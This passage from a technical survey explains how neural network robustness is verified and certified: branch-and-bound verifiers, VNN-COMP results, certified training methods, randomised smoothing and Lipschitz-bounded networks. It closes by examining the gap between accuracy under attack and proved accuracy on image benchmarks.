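Branch and bound divides the problem into cases and calculates a bound for each. If the bound is positive, that case is finished. Otherwise the verifier divides it again.

Suppose the verifier splits on the first ReLU and keeps the straight line for the second.

- **First ReLU inactive (x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0).** Its output is 0, so m(x) ≥ 3 − (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = 2 − (x₁ − x₂)/2. The difference x₁ − x₂ is at most 2, so the margin is at least 1. This case is finished.
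- **First ReLU active (x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0).** Its output is x₁ + x₂, so m(x) ≥ 3 − (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = 2 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂. The lowest value is 0, at the corner (1, 1). This case needs another split.

The verifier now splits the active case on the second ReLU, which leaves nothing to approximate.

- **Both active.** The margin is 3 − (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 3 − 2x₁, which is at least 1.
- **First active, second inactive.** The margin is 3 − (x₁ + x₂), which is also at least 1.

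The three finished cases cover the whole square and each has a lower bound of 1, so the smallest margin is at least 1. The margin at (1, 0) is exactly 1, so the bound is exact. The verifier needed three cases rather than four because the straight line was good enough to finish the first without splitting it again.

A verifier can also split the inputs. Cutting the square in half at x₁ = 0 narrows the range of inputs to each ReLU, so the lines that bound the ReLU can fit it more closely. The linear bound on the margin is 1/3 on the right half, where each ReLU's input lies between −1 and 2, and 5/3 on the left half. Both bounds are positive, so one cut proves robustness, though it does not find the exact minimum. Splitting inputs suits networks with few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks, which have five. An image has thousands, so verifiers for image classifiers usually split on ReLUs.

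### Current verifiers

α,β-CROWN combines these methods. It calculates linear bounds with optimised slopes, branches where they fall short, and processes many branches at once on a graphics processor. The β refers to an extra set of adjustable numbers that bring the condition defining each branch, such as x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, into the bound. In the example above, the bounds come out the same without those conditions, because the worst corner in every case satisfies them. In larger networks they often make a difference.

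A user can also stop the branching early and keep the bound reached so far. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang et al.) reports that stopping early certified more images than verifiers based on semidefinite programming, a slow method that usually gives very tight bounds, in about a thousandth of the time. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al.) describes a more recent addition that uses linear constraints to cut away parts of the remaining problem.

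MN-BaB, from 2022, also uses branch and bound, but it can bound several ReLUs jointly ("MN" stands for multi-neuron). In the two-input network, the outputs of the two ReLUs never add up to more than x₁ + 1, whereas the separate lines allow x₁ + 2. The joint bound gives m(x) ≥ 2 − x₁, which is at least 1, so MN-BaB finds the exact answer without branching. Joint bounds take longer to calculate, and a large network has far too many groups of ReLUs to try them all. Other verifiers use techniques from logic solvers. NeuralSAT records combinations of ReLU states that lead to a contradiction, so that it can avoid repeating them.

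### The verification competition

Since 2020, verifiers have competed every year in VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules. Each task consists of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. The organisers run all the verifiers on cloud computers of equal cost. The time limits within one benchmark should add up to no more than six hours, so a set of 100 tasks allows about three and a half minutes each.

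A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns nothing and a wrong answer loses 150. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only if the guess is right more than 93.75% of the time. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce an input that demonstrates it. This means a false proof can go unpenalised if no other tool finds a counterexample and the organisers don't know the answer in advance.

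The main track in July 2026 had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 tasks. The best tool on each benchmark scores 100.

| Tool | Total score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |

α,β-CROWN, which has won every year since 2021, settled about 94% of the tasks. Vibecheck was new. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and it finished less than 3% behind a verifier that researchers had been improving for years. It had published methods to draw on, including bound propagation and α-CROWN's adjustable slopes.

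SuperSimple is a deliberately basic entry that runs PGD, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and never branches. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs, so most of the difficulty lies in the proofs. The comparison somewhat understates what simple bounds can do, because some benchmarks leave out images that plain CROWN can certify.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, as some of the winner's results from the previous year show (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

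| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Time per task | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 125 of 200 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 129 of 200 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 175 of 200 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | at most 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

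In the original ACAS Xu study, some checks took days and others never finished. Three tools now complete each of the 186 checks within two minutes. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its tasks let the attacker alter only one pixel, which can leave most ReLUs in a fixed state. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but their tasks allow a change of 1/255 to every value in the image, and they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs.

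These shares are not certified accuracies. For the transformers and both sets of residual networks, they describe only the harder images, because the α,β-CROWN team chose the tasks and removed the images that simple bounds could certify.

Another benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites networks without changing the function they compute. It adds ReLUs whose state is uncertain, which makes the same property harder to prove. Verification difficulty therefore depends on how a network computes its function as well as on the function itself, and training can influence how it does this.

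### Why adversarially trained networks defeat verifiers

Mao and colleagues ran the MN-BaB verifier on ten adversarially trained networks, two for each of five combinations of dataset and perturbation budget. They tested ten images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and certified none of the images. One network classified handwritten digits with 98.97% accuracy under AutoAttack, so most of its ten images were probably robust.

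Adversarial training lowers the loss at the images that PGD finds, but it does not keep the calculated ranges inside the network narrow or hold ReLUs in a fixed state. Small errors in the bounds also grow from layer to layer. Suppose each layer replaces two numbers with their sum and difference, and the inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1. After two layers, the values are 2x₁ and 2x₂, which lie between −2 and 2, but interval arithmetic gives −4 to 4. After ten layers, the true range is −32 to 32 and the calculated one is −1,024 to 1,024. Linear bounds would give the exact range here, but they lose accuracy at every ReLU whose state is uncertain.

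Now compare the two-input network with a simpler one:

m(x) = 3 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

m′(x) = 3 − 2 ReLU(x₁)

Both networks have a worst margin of 1, so adversarial training does not favour either. For the second, interval arithmetic bounds ReLU(x₁) between 0 and 1 and gives a lower bound on the margin of 3 − 2 = 1, which is exact. Certified training favours networks like the second, but they are less flexible, since m′ does not depend on x₂.

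### How certified training builds its loss

Certified training computes a lower bound on each margin for every training image, then calculates the loss using those bounds in place of the network's real margins. Kaulen and colleagues call the result the verified loss. It is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, so reducing it also limits the loss that any allowed change to the image can cause. The PGD loss, by contrast, is a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

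The main methods differ in the region they bound and the tools they use:

- **IBP** calculates interval bounds for the full budget through the whole network.
- **CROWN-IBP** uses interval bounds for the inner layers and linear bounds for the final output, which is much cheaper than running CROWN on every layer.
- **SABR** first runs PGD to find a damaging image, then applies IBP to a small box around it. The box's radius is a fixed fraction λ of the budget.
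- **TAPS** divides the network in two. It applies IBP to the first part and then runs PGD on the second part, within the ranges that IBP has calculated. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel. A variant called STAPS starts from SABR's small box.
- **MTL-IBP** calculates the PGD loss and the IBP loss separately and takes a weighted average.

The formula for MTL-IBP is

L = (1 − α) · L_PGD + α · L_IBP

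With α = 0 this is ordinary adversarial training, and with α = 1 it is pure IBP training. (This α has nothing to do with the slopes in α-CROWN.)

With two classes, the cross-entropy loss at margin m is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), so the losses are easy to compare on the two-input network with c = 3.

| Method | Margin used | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered input | 3 | 0.05 |
| PGD | 1 | 0.31 |
| SABR, λ = 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
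| CROWN-IBP | 0 | 0.69 |
| MTL-IBP, α = 0.5 | 1 and −1 | 0.81 |
| TAPS | −1 | 1.31 |
| IBP | −1 | 1.31 |

For SABR, suppose the small box is centred on (0.75, 0), so it just touches the right-hand edge of the square. Each ReLU then outputs at most 1.25, and the margin is at least 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. TAPS does no better than IBP here because all of the error arises in the first layer, before TAPS switches to PGD. It needs a deeper network to do better.

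With SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP, the training loss is no longer guaranteed to cover the worst case. For instance, the small box SABR uses in training may not contain the most damaging image. This doesn't weaken the certificates, because a sound verifier checks the finished network separately, regardless of how it was trained.

During training, the perturbation budget rises gradually from zero to its target, because the bounds are too loose at first for the network to learn from. Early IBP training needed hundreds of passes through the data for this phase. Later work shortened it with better initial weights and a penalty that controls how many ReLUs are active.

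Comparisons between the methods depend heavily on tuning. When Mao and colleagues tuned each method with the same care, the advantage of the newer ones shrank. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, MTL-IBP had almost the same certified accuracy as plain IBP, although its clean accuracy was about six points higher. Kaulen and colleagues tuned the methods across the whole trade-off between clean and certified accuracy and found that none was best everywhere. SABR generally did best where clean accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP gave stronger certified results.

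Even networks trained for certification can take a lot of computation to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark of six MTL-IBP networks. Its proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and 2,994 of the 60,000 checks timed out. Those timeouts alone used about 35 days of computing time. On CIFAR-10, widening the network raised the number of timeouts from 658 to 1,433 at a perturbation radius of 2/255 but made almost no difference at 8/255.

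### Why the loosest bounds train the best networks

Researchers have tried training with several tighter bounds, but Mao and colleagues report that these often gave worse results than interval bound propagation (IBP), the least precise of all, even though tighter bounds bring the training loss closer to the true worst case. All of the best certified accuracies in their benchmark come from methods built on IBP.

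This is partly because the network changes during training. Interval bounds are very loose on an ordinary network, but IBP training favors weights that make the bounds tight, as in the simpler of the two networks above. How loose a bound is at the start of training is therefore a poor predictor of how loose it will be at the end.

Mao and colleagues cite two earlier explanations for why tighter bounds would do worse, both about how the loss responds when training adjusts the weights. Lee and others proposed in 2021 that tighter relaxations make the loss less smooth, so that its gradient changes abruptly. A training step that follows the current gradient may then do little good. In 2022, Jovanović and others pointed to discontinuity (sudden jumps in the loss) and sensitivity (large effects from small changes in the weights).

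The margin 1 + ReLU(z), with z = x₁ + x₂ + b, shows how a jump can occur. Here b is a weight and the inputs x₁ and x₂ again lie between −1 and 1. Because the ReLU raises the margin, linear relaxation needs a line that bounds the ReLU from below. A common rule uses the line 0 if z's range extends further below zero than above, and the line z otherwise.

| b | Range of the ReLU's input | Line below the ReLU | Linear bound | Interval bound |
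|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | −2.01 to 1.99 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | −1.99 to 2.01 | z | −0.99 | 1 |

The true minimum is 1 in both rows. Changing b by 0.02 moves the linear bound by almost 2, and the gradient on either side does not reflect this jump. α-CROWN would avoid the jump by searching for the best slope, but that means solving an extra optimisation problem for each training image.

Sensitivity has a similar source. If a ReLU's input ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive, the line that bounds the ReLU from above has a slope of u/(u − l), a ratio that does not appear in interval bounds. Both l and u depend on the weights of earlier layers, so changing one weight alters the slopes of many lines, and the effects multiply through the network.

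The evidence is mixed on whether looser bounds are generally better for training. In Mao and colleagues' results, CROWN-IBP, which uses tighter bounds than plain IBP, has higher certified accuracy by 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and by 2.3 points on TinyImageNet at 1/255, but is 2.7 points lower on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. SABR and MTL-IBP beat plain IBP in all three settings, though only narrowly at 8/255, and their losses are usually closer to the true worst case than IBP's. SABR shrinks the box and MTL-IBP mixes in the PGD loss, so both avoid the sloped linear bounds that make other tight methods hard to train with.

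## Randomised smoothing and Lipschitz bounds

The verifiers in the last section follow an image's possible values through the network layer by layer, which becomes slow and imprecise in large networks. Randomised smoothing needs only the labels that a network gives to noisy copies of an image, so it works with classifiers of any size or design. Its guarantees cover Euclidean changes and become much weaker when extended to maximum-norm changes. Lipschitz-bounded networks also give Euclidean guarantees, but without random sampling.

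### From noisy copies to a radius

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier f, called the base classifier, into a smoothed classifier g. The smoothed classifier gives an image the label that f gives most often when random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every pixel value. With σ = 0.25, the noise typically shifts a pixel value by about 64 brightness levels. Its Euclidean length on a CIFAR-10 image is about 14, which is far larger than the changes that the guarantee covers.

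Let p be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most common label. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that if p is above one half, g gives that label to every image within a Euclidean distance of

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It is 0 for a probability of 0.5 and 2.33 for 0.99, so with σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99 the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

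With two classes, the proof goes as follows.

1. An attacker moves the image a distance r in some direction. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it and keeps its shape.
2. All that is known about f is that it labels a share p of the original cloud correctly. Many base classifiers fit that description, and the proof looks for the one that does worst on the moved cloud.
3. The worst one makes its errors at the points that become relatively more common after the move, which are those furthest out in the direction of the move. Its errors therefore fill everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to that direction. (This step uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics.)
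4. To leave a share p of the original cloud on the correct side, the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) from the image. After the move it is closer by r, so the correct share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability.
5. That share stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

In the example, the boundary is 0.58 away. A change of length 0.3 lowers the worst-case share of correct labels from 99% to 87%, and a change of length 0.58 lowers it to 50%. No formula that uses only p can certify a larger radius, because f might be the classifier in step 3.

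The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier g. The underlying network f may be as easy to fool as any other, and a single run of f on a clean image carries no guarantee. An operator who certifies g but deploys f alone to save time has not certified the model in use.

### Samples, errors and abstentions

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so a program must estimate it. In the standard procedure, the program first runs f on 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label. It then runs f on 100,000 fresh copies, counts how many get that label, and uses the count to compute a lower bound on p. If the bound is above one half, it replaces p in the formula. Otherwise the program abstains and certifies nothing.

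The error rate is usually set so that, for each image, there is at most a 0.1% chance that the random noise samples are unrepresentative enough for the program to report too large a radius. This chance does not depend on the attack. An evaluator who certifies 10,000 images should expect up to ten false certificates. Cohen and colleagues corrected their certified accuracy for this on 500 ImageNet images and found a negligible difference.

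The number of samples limits the radius. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, the bound on p is 0.001 to the power 1/100,000, or about 0.99993. With σ = 0.25, this gives a radius of about 0.95, the largest possible for any image. The table shows the effect of the sample size at this noise level and an error rate of 0.1%.

| Noisy copies | Radius if 99% agree | Radius if all agree |
|---|---|---|
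| 1,000 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Unlimited | 0.58 | No limit |

Reaching a radius of 1.0 at this noise level would take about 218,000 noisy copies, all classified the same way. Adding more noise makes it possible to reach large radii with fewer copies, but it also hides detail the classifier needs, so accuracy at small radii falls. Large images tolerate more noise than small ones because their neighbouring pixels share much of the same information.

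On a 2018 graphics card, certification took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image. At that speed, certifying the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take about 42 hours and the 50,000 ImageNet validation images 64 days, so papers usually certify a few hundred ImageNet images. The runs are independent, so they can be spread over many processors.

Predicting a label without a radius needs fewer copies. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the program abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close to call. It abstained on 4% with 1,000 copies and 1% with 10,000. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit this, because the certificate doesn't guarantee that the program will return a label. A change just inside the certified radius leaves g's label the same but can bring the vote so close to a tie that the program usually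 abstains.

### Cleaning the image first

The formula gives a useful radius only if the base classifier is accurate under heavy noise. Ordinary networks are not, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. The same need arises outside image classification. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) applied smoothing to the numerical features of network traffic before a language model classified them. Models trained only on clean data had certified accuracies of 14% to 57%. Further training on noisy data raised this to between 68% and 100% on two of three datasets.

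Retraining a large model for each noise level takes a lot of compute. In 2020, Hadi Salman and others proposed denoised smoothing, which puts a noise-removing network in front of an ordinary classifier. The proof still holds because the two networks together count as the base classifier. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and others used a ready-made diffusion model as the noise remover, so they did not have to train either network. They matched the diffusion model's step to the noise level σ and removed all the noise in one pass, since many small passes are slow and let errors build up. Diffusion purification, described earlier, uses similar parts, but its robustness figures come from testing it against attacks, not from a proof.

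Denoising an image in one pass leaves errors, which grow with the amount of noise. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trained the classifier to handle the worst of these errors. For each training image, they drew random noise, adjusted it with a gradient step to raise the classifier's loss after denoising, and trained on the result. The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet, starting with the original 2019 method.

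| Euclidean radius | No cleaning, trained on noise | Cleaning, ordinary classifier | Cleaning, classifier trained on cleaned images | Cleaning, classifier trained on worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 62% | 68% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 54% | 59% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 30% | 39% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 13% | 22% | 29% |

In the last column, σ is 0.5 for the first two rows, with 79% clean accuracy, and 1.0 for the others, with 68%. The column's figures come from only 100 images, so each could be off by nearly ten points, which is more than its six-point lead over the previous column at a radius of 0.5. The improvement since 2019 is much larger. A radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel value by 255 levels or 1,000 values by 8 levels each.

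Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 69.6% of 500 CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.25, 62.8% at 0.5 and 46.6% at 1.0, with a clean accuracy of 75.2%. They drew 10,000 noisy copies of each image, so certifying at a radius of 1.0 requires noise with a σ of at least 0.5. All the CIFAR-10 methods they compared used the same fairly small classifier, and a larger one might do better.

Other recent work adapts smoothing to each image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses a second model to pick the noise level, so that easy images can get large radii without reducing accuracy on difficult ones. The original proof assumes that the noise level stays the same when the attacker changes the image, so the second model's choice must also be robust, and smoothing that model ensures this. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) starts from pure noise and uses the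 input image to guide a long series of denoising steps. It limits the image's total influence with methods from differential privacy, a theory of how much a random output can reveal about its input. This can improve both clean and certified accuracy on ImageNet.

### Networks that cannot change quickly

A function has a Lipschitz constant of L if moving its input by a distance d never changes its output by more than L × d. If L bounds how fast the margin can change, an attacker needs a change of at least

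R = margin / L

to bring the margin to zero. In the two-input network with c = 3, the margin is 3 at the clean input (0, 0). It falls fastest, at a rate of 2, where both ReLUs are active and the margin is 3 − 2x₁, so the certified radius is 3/2 = 1.5. The nearest point where the margin reaches zero is (1.5, 0), so here the certificate is exact.

Smoothing also limits how fast a classifier's output can change. Two groups showed in 2019 that Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, whatever the base classifier. Dividing Φ⁻¹(p) by 1/σ gives the smoothing radius, σΦ⁻¹(p). A Lipschitz-bounded network has a similar limit built into its layers, so it needs no noise.

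Finding the exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is NP-hard, but multiplying the constants of its layers gives an upper bound. In the two-input network, the first layer (the sum and difference of the inputs) stretches every vector by a factor of √2, the ReLUs stretch nothing, and the last layer stretches by at most √2. The product is 2, which equals the network's true constant, but usually the product is far too high. For example, if one layer doubles x₁ and halves x₂ and the next does the reverse, together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 4. With ten such pairs, the product is about a million, although the true constant is still 1.

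Designers use orthogonal layers, which preserve the length of every vector, to keep the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants at 1 at any depth. If the vector of a network's ten scores changes by no more than the image does, the difference between any two scores changes by at most √2 times as much. A horse picture whose correct score leads the next highest by 0.5 has a certified radius of 0.5/√2, or about 0.35. This covers the common test radius of 72/255 (0.28) but not 108/255 (0.42).

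Keeping layers orthogonal during training takes a lot of computation, and most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million parameters. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled the approach to two billion parameters in *LipNeXt*. Their training method moves each weight matrix along the set of orthogonal matrices using a few multiplications, and removes the accumulated error once per pass through the data. They also replaced convolutions, the usual way of combining neighbouring pixels, with shifts of the image features. They proved that a single-channel convolution that wraps around at the edges preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

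| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million parameters | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million parameters | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 512 million parameters, with synthetic images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Without extra data, the larger network does better at the smallest radius and worse at the other two, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. On ImageNet, their best model for a radius of 36/255 has 57.0% clean and 41.2% certified accuracy. A separate model, trained for a radius of 1.0, has 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy.

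Limiting how fast scores can change also makes these networks harder to train. *LiST* (2026) argues that fixing the Lipschitz constant at 1 often prevents a network from producing the large margins that certification needs. Multiplying all of a trained network's scores by ten does not enlarge its certified radius, because the margin and the constant both grow tenfold. But scaling the scores during training changes the loss and therefore what the network learns, so *LiST* treats the constant as an explicit part of training.

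### Choosing between the two

At a radius of 1.0 on ImageNet, smoothing reaches 64% certified accuracy, compared with 22.4% for the two-billion-parameter Lipschitz network. Even the 2019 smoothed classifier does better than that network, at 37%. On CIFAR-10, the Lipschitz approach does at least as well as smoothing at small radii. It certifies 81.7% of images at 0.14, while Hedayatnia's smoothed classifier gets 75.2% right without any attack. The two approaches are about level near 0.25, and smoothing leads from about 0.4 upwards. These comparisons are rough because the models differ in size and training data.

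A Lipschitz certificate takes one run of the network and a division, while smoothing takes thousands of runs. It also has no error rate and never abstains because of a close vote. But the developer has to build the network from special layers and train it from scratch, whereas smoothing can use an existing model. Cullen and colleagues also describe Lipschitz methods as faster but less flexible, and often limited to smaller radii.

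In *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) combine randomised smoothing with Lipschitz bounds by adding random noise inside a Lipschitz-bounded network. They report higher certified accuracy than either approach alone, including 41.1% on ImageNet at a radius of 1.0. Their comparison needs checking because it gives plain smoothing with σ = 0.5 a certified accuracy of 0% at that radius, where Cohen and colleagues measured 37%.

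### Attacks on smoothed classifiers

An attack that succeeds beyond the certified radius puts an upper limit on the true radius. Cohen and colleagues ran PGD on a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25, averaging the gradient over 1,000 noisy copies at each of 20 steps. On some images, the attack succeeded at 1.5 times the certified radius, so the certified radius was at least two-thirds of the true one. Failures on the other images are harder to interpret, because the attack raised the average loss, which is not quite the same as changing the majority vote. Cohen and colleagues also did not try to develop a stronger attack.

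The canary audit by Jung and Szyller included a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier with the same noise level. The classifier learned the wrong labels of 234 of the 500 canaries, which are mislabelled training images. The learned canaries had an average certified radius of 0.061, compared with 0.449 for ordinary images. Attacks within a radius of 0.25 restored the correct label on 26.9% of the learned canaries, but never inside a certified region. The attacks failed on the other 73%, even though they searched out to about four times the average certified radius. Either many of those certificates are much too small or the attack was too weak. A stronger audit partly supports the second explanation. Jung and Szyller twice moved the canaries closer to the decision boundary and retrained the classifier, after which attacks succeeded on 41.75%.

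A targeted attack caused a version trained without canaries to misclassify 7.45% of the ordinary images it had labelled correctly, leaving an accuracy of about 69%. Hedayatnia and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 61% at a radius of 0.25 for the original smoothing method, which has almost the same clean accuracy. That suggests a gap of roughly eight points at this radius, though the two networks differ and a better attack would narrow it.

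### How much of the slack comes from sampling

Estimating the radius from samples reduces it only slightly when a modest share of the noisy copies get a different label. In the table of sample sizes above, with 99% agreement, 100,000 copies give a radius within 2% of the exact one, and 10,000 copies give one within 5%. The reduction becomes large when nearly all the copies agree.

The two-input network with c = 3 shows both cases. Its nearest error is 1.5 away, which is three standard deviations when σ = 0.5, so about 0.135% of noisy copies get the wrong label. The exact p gives a radius of 1.50, and 100,000 samples typically give 1.46. When σ = 0.25, the nearest error is six standard deviations away and only about one copy in a billion is wrong. All 100,000 samples will almost certainly agree, and the program then certifies a radius of 0.95, which is 0.55 below the exact value entirely because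 of sampling.

The number of samples limits the certified radius most when each run takes a lot of compute. Li could do only 200 runs of the language model per input, which limits the radius to 0.46 at σ = 0.25. The lowest median radius Li reports is 0.45, so about half or more of the inputs at that noise level were at the limit.

The largest certified radii also require almost all copies to get the same label. With σ = 1.0 and 10,000 copies, as in the ImageNet results above, an image gets a radius of 3.0 only if no more than three copies get a different label. If p were known exactly, a rate of 13 in 10,000 would be acceptable.

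The rest of the slack would remain even with unlimited samples, because the formula uses p but not the location of the errors. Suppose a classifier takes a single number as input and is wrong only between −0.6 and 0.6. With σ = 1, about 55% of the noisy copies of the input 0 fall outside that band, so the smoothed classifier is correct at 0 and gets a certified radius of 0.12. At any other input, even fewer copies fall inside the band, so the smoothed classifier is correct everywhere and its true radius is infinite. Cohen and colleagues use a similar construction to show that the certified radius can be arbitrarily small even when the true radius is infinite. The formula is exact for a linear base classifier with two classes.

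The standard procedure reduces the certified radius a little more by assuming that every copy without the top label belongs to a single rival class. Suppose the top label gets 60% of the votes and no other gets more than 10%. With σ = 0.25, the procedure gives a radius of 0.06, while a version of the theorem that uses both shares gives 0.19. In practice, one rival usually gets most of the remaining votes, so the loss is small.

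Information about the local slope could tighten the certified bounds. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (Zhang and Frank, 2026) uses it for models that predict a number rather than a class. The paper's simplest certificate uses only how much the output varies under noise. For a linear model and an input change of length 2σ, its bound on the output shift is 3.7 times the true shift. Adding the slope makes the bound exact in this case, and it gave significantly larger certified radii for a network that predicts how far a handwritten digit has been rotated.

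## How large the gap is and what causes it

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in the maximum norm, the best network on the RobustBench leaderboard labels 73.71% of images correctly under attack. The best certified accuracy for a standard ReLU network at the same budget is about 36%. The two figures are about 38 percentage points apart, but they belong to different networks. On the certified network, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy differ by less than one percentage point.

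### Three distances under one name

Attacking a single network gives an upper bound on its true robust accuracy, and verifying the same network gives a lower bound. "The gap" can mean the distance between these two bounds.

Papers more often compare the network that has the highest accuracy under attack with the one that has the highest certified accuracy. The difference roughly shows how much measured robustness a developer currently gives up by insisting on proofs. The two networks usually differ in size, training data and training method, so their scores don't bound the true robust accuracy of either one.

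Users mostly want to know how far a reported figure is from a network's true robust accuracy. If a network has both an attacked and a certified figure, neither can be off by more than the difference between them. The true robust accuracy of a network with only an attacked figure could be anywhere from zero to that figure.

Comparisons across threat models are even less informative. Dhar and colleagues present their network as narrowing the gap between provable and empirical robustness, but they compare proofs for Euclidean changes with attacks that make maximum-norm changes. To cover every maximum-norm change of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a Euclidean certificate needs a radius of 1.74. At the heavier of their two noise levels, they certify 23.4% of images at a radius of 1.5 and 12.5% at 2.0, so the share their proofs cover at 8/255 in the maximum norm lies between those two figures.

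### Results on one architecture

Mao and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison because they trained the same architecture in eight ways, two adversarial and six certified. The network, CNN7, has seven layers and more than 10 million parameters. For each dataset and maximum-norm budget, the table shows the adversarially trained network with the highest accuracy under attack and the certified network with the highest certified accuracy. (TinyImageNet contains photographs of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes.)

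| Dataset and budget | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: attacked | Certified training: clean | Certified training: attacked | Certified training: proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47% | 98.97% | 99.16% | 98.58% | 98.52% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.51% | 95.02% | 98.56% | 94.66% | 93.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 89.18% | 72.42% | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.95% | 42.48% | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |
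| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.79% | 33.16% | 35.97% | 28.49% | 27.73% |

On the certified networks, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy differ by 0.06 to 3.28 percentage points, so attacks and proofs together leave few images undecided. The gap is largest on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255, where 328 of the 10,000 test images remain undecided.

Certified training lowers clean accuracy much more than adversarial training does, and the loss grows with the perturbation budget. With ordinary training, the same network labels 99.50% of MNIST images, 91.27% of CIFAR-10 images and 47.96% of TinyImageNet images correctly. Certified training lowers the MNIST figure by only a third of a point at a budget of 0.1. On CIFAR-10 the loss is 12 points at 2/255 and 37 points at 8/255, compared with 12 points for adversarial training at 8/255. Certified accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy,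 so at 8/255 it is at most about 54%.

The one certified network in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table, a five-layer network trained with CROWN-IBP and published in 2020, provides a second check. Its accuracy is 44.73% on clean images and 32.64% under AutoAttack, and its proved accuracy is 32.24%. The last two figures differ by 40 images in 10,000, so AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for at most 40 images, a limit that few evaluations can establish.

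### Where the 38 points come from

The CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 allow a rough split of the difference between the best attacked network and the best certified one.

| Network and measurement | Accuracy at 8/255 | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Best RobustBench network, attacked | 73.71% | |
| CNN7 with the best adversarial training, attacked | 42.48% | 31.2 points |
| CNN7 with certified training (MTL-IBP), attacked | 36.02% | 6.5 points |
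| The same certified network, proved | 35.41% | 0.6 points |

Both figures behind the 31-point drop come from AutoAttack, so the drop involves no proofs. Both networks are adversarially trained, but the leaderboard network is much larger, and its developers used a different training recipe and added 300 million synthetic images to the dataset's 50,000 training images.

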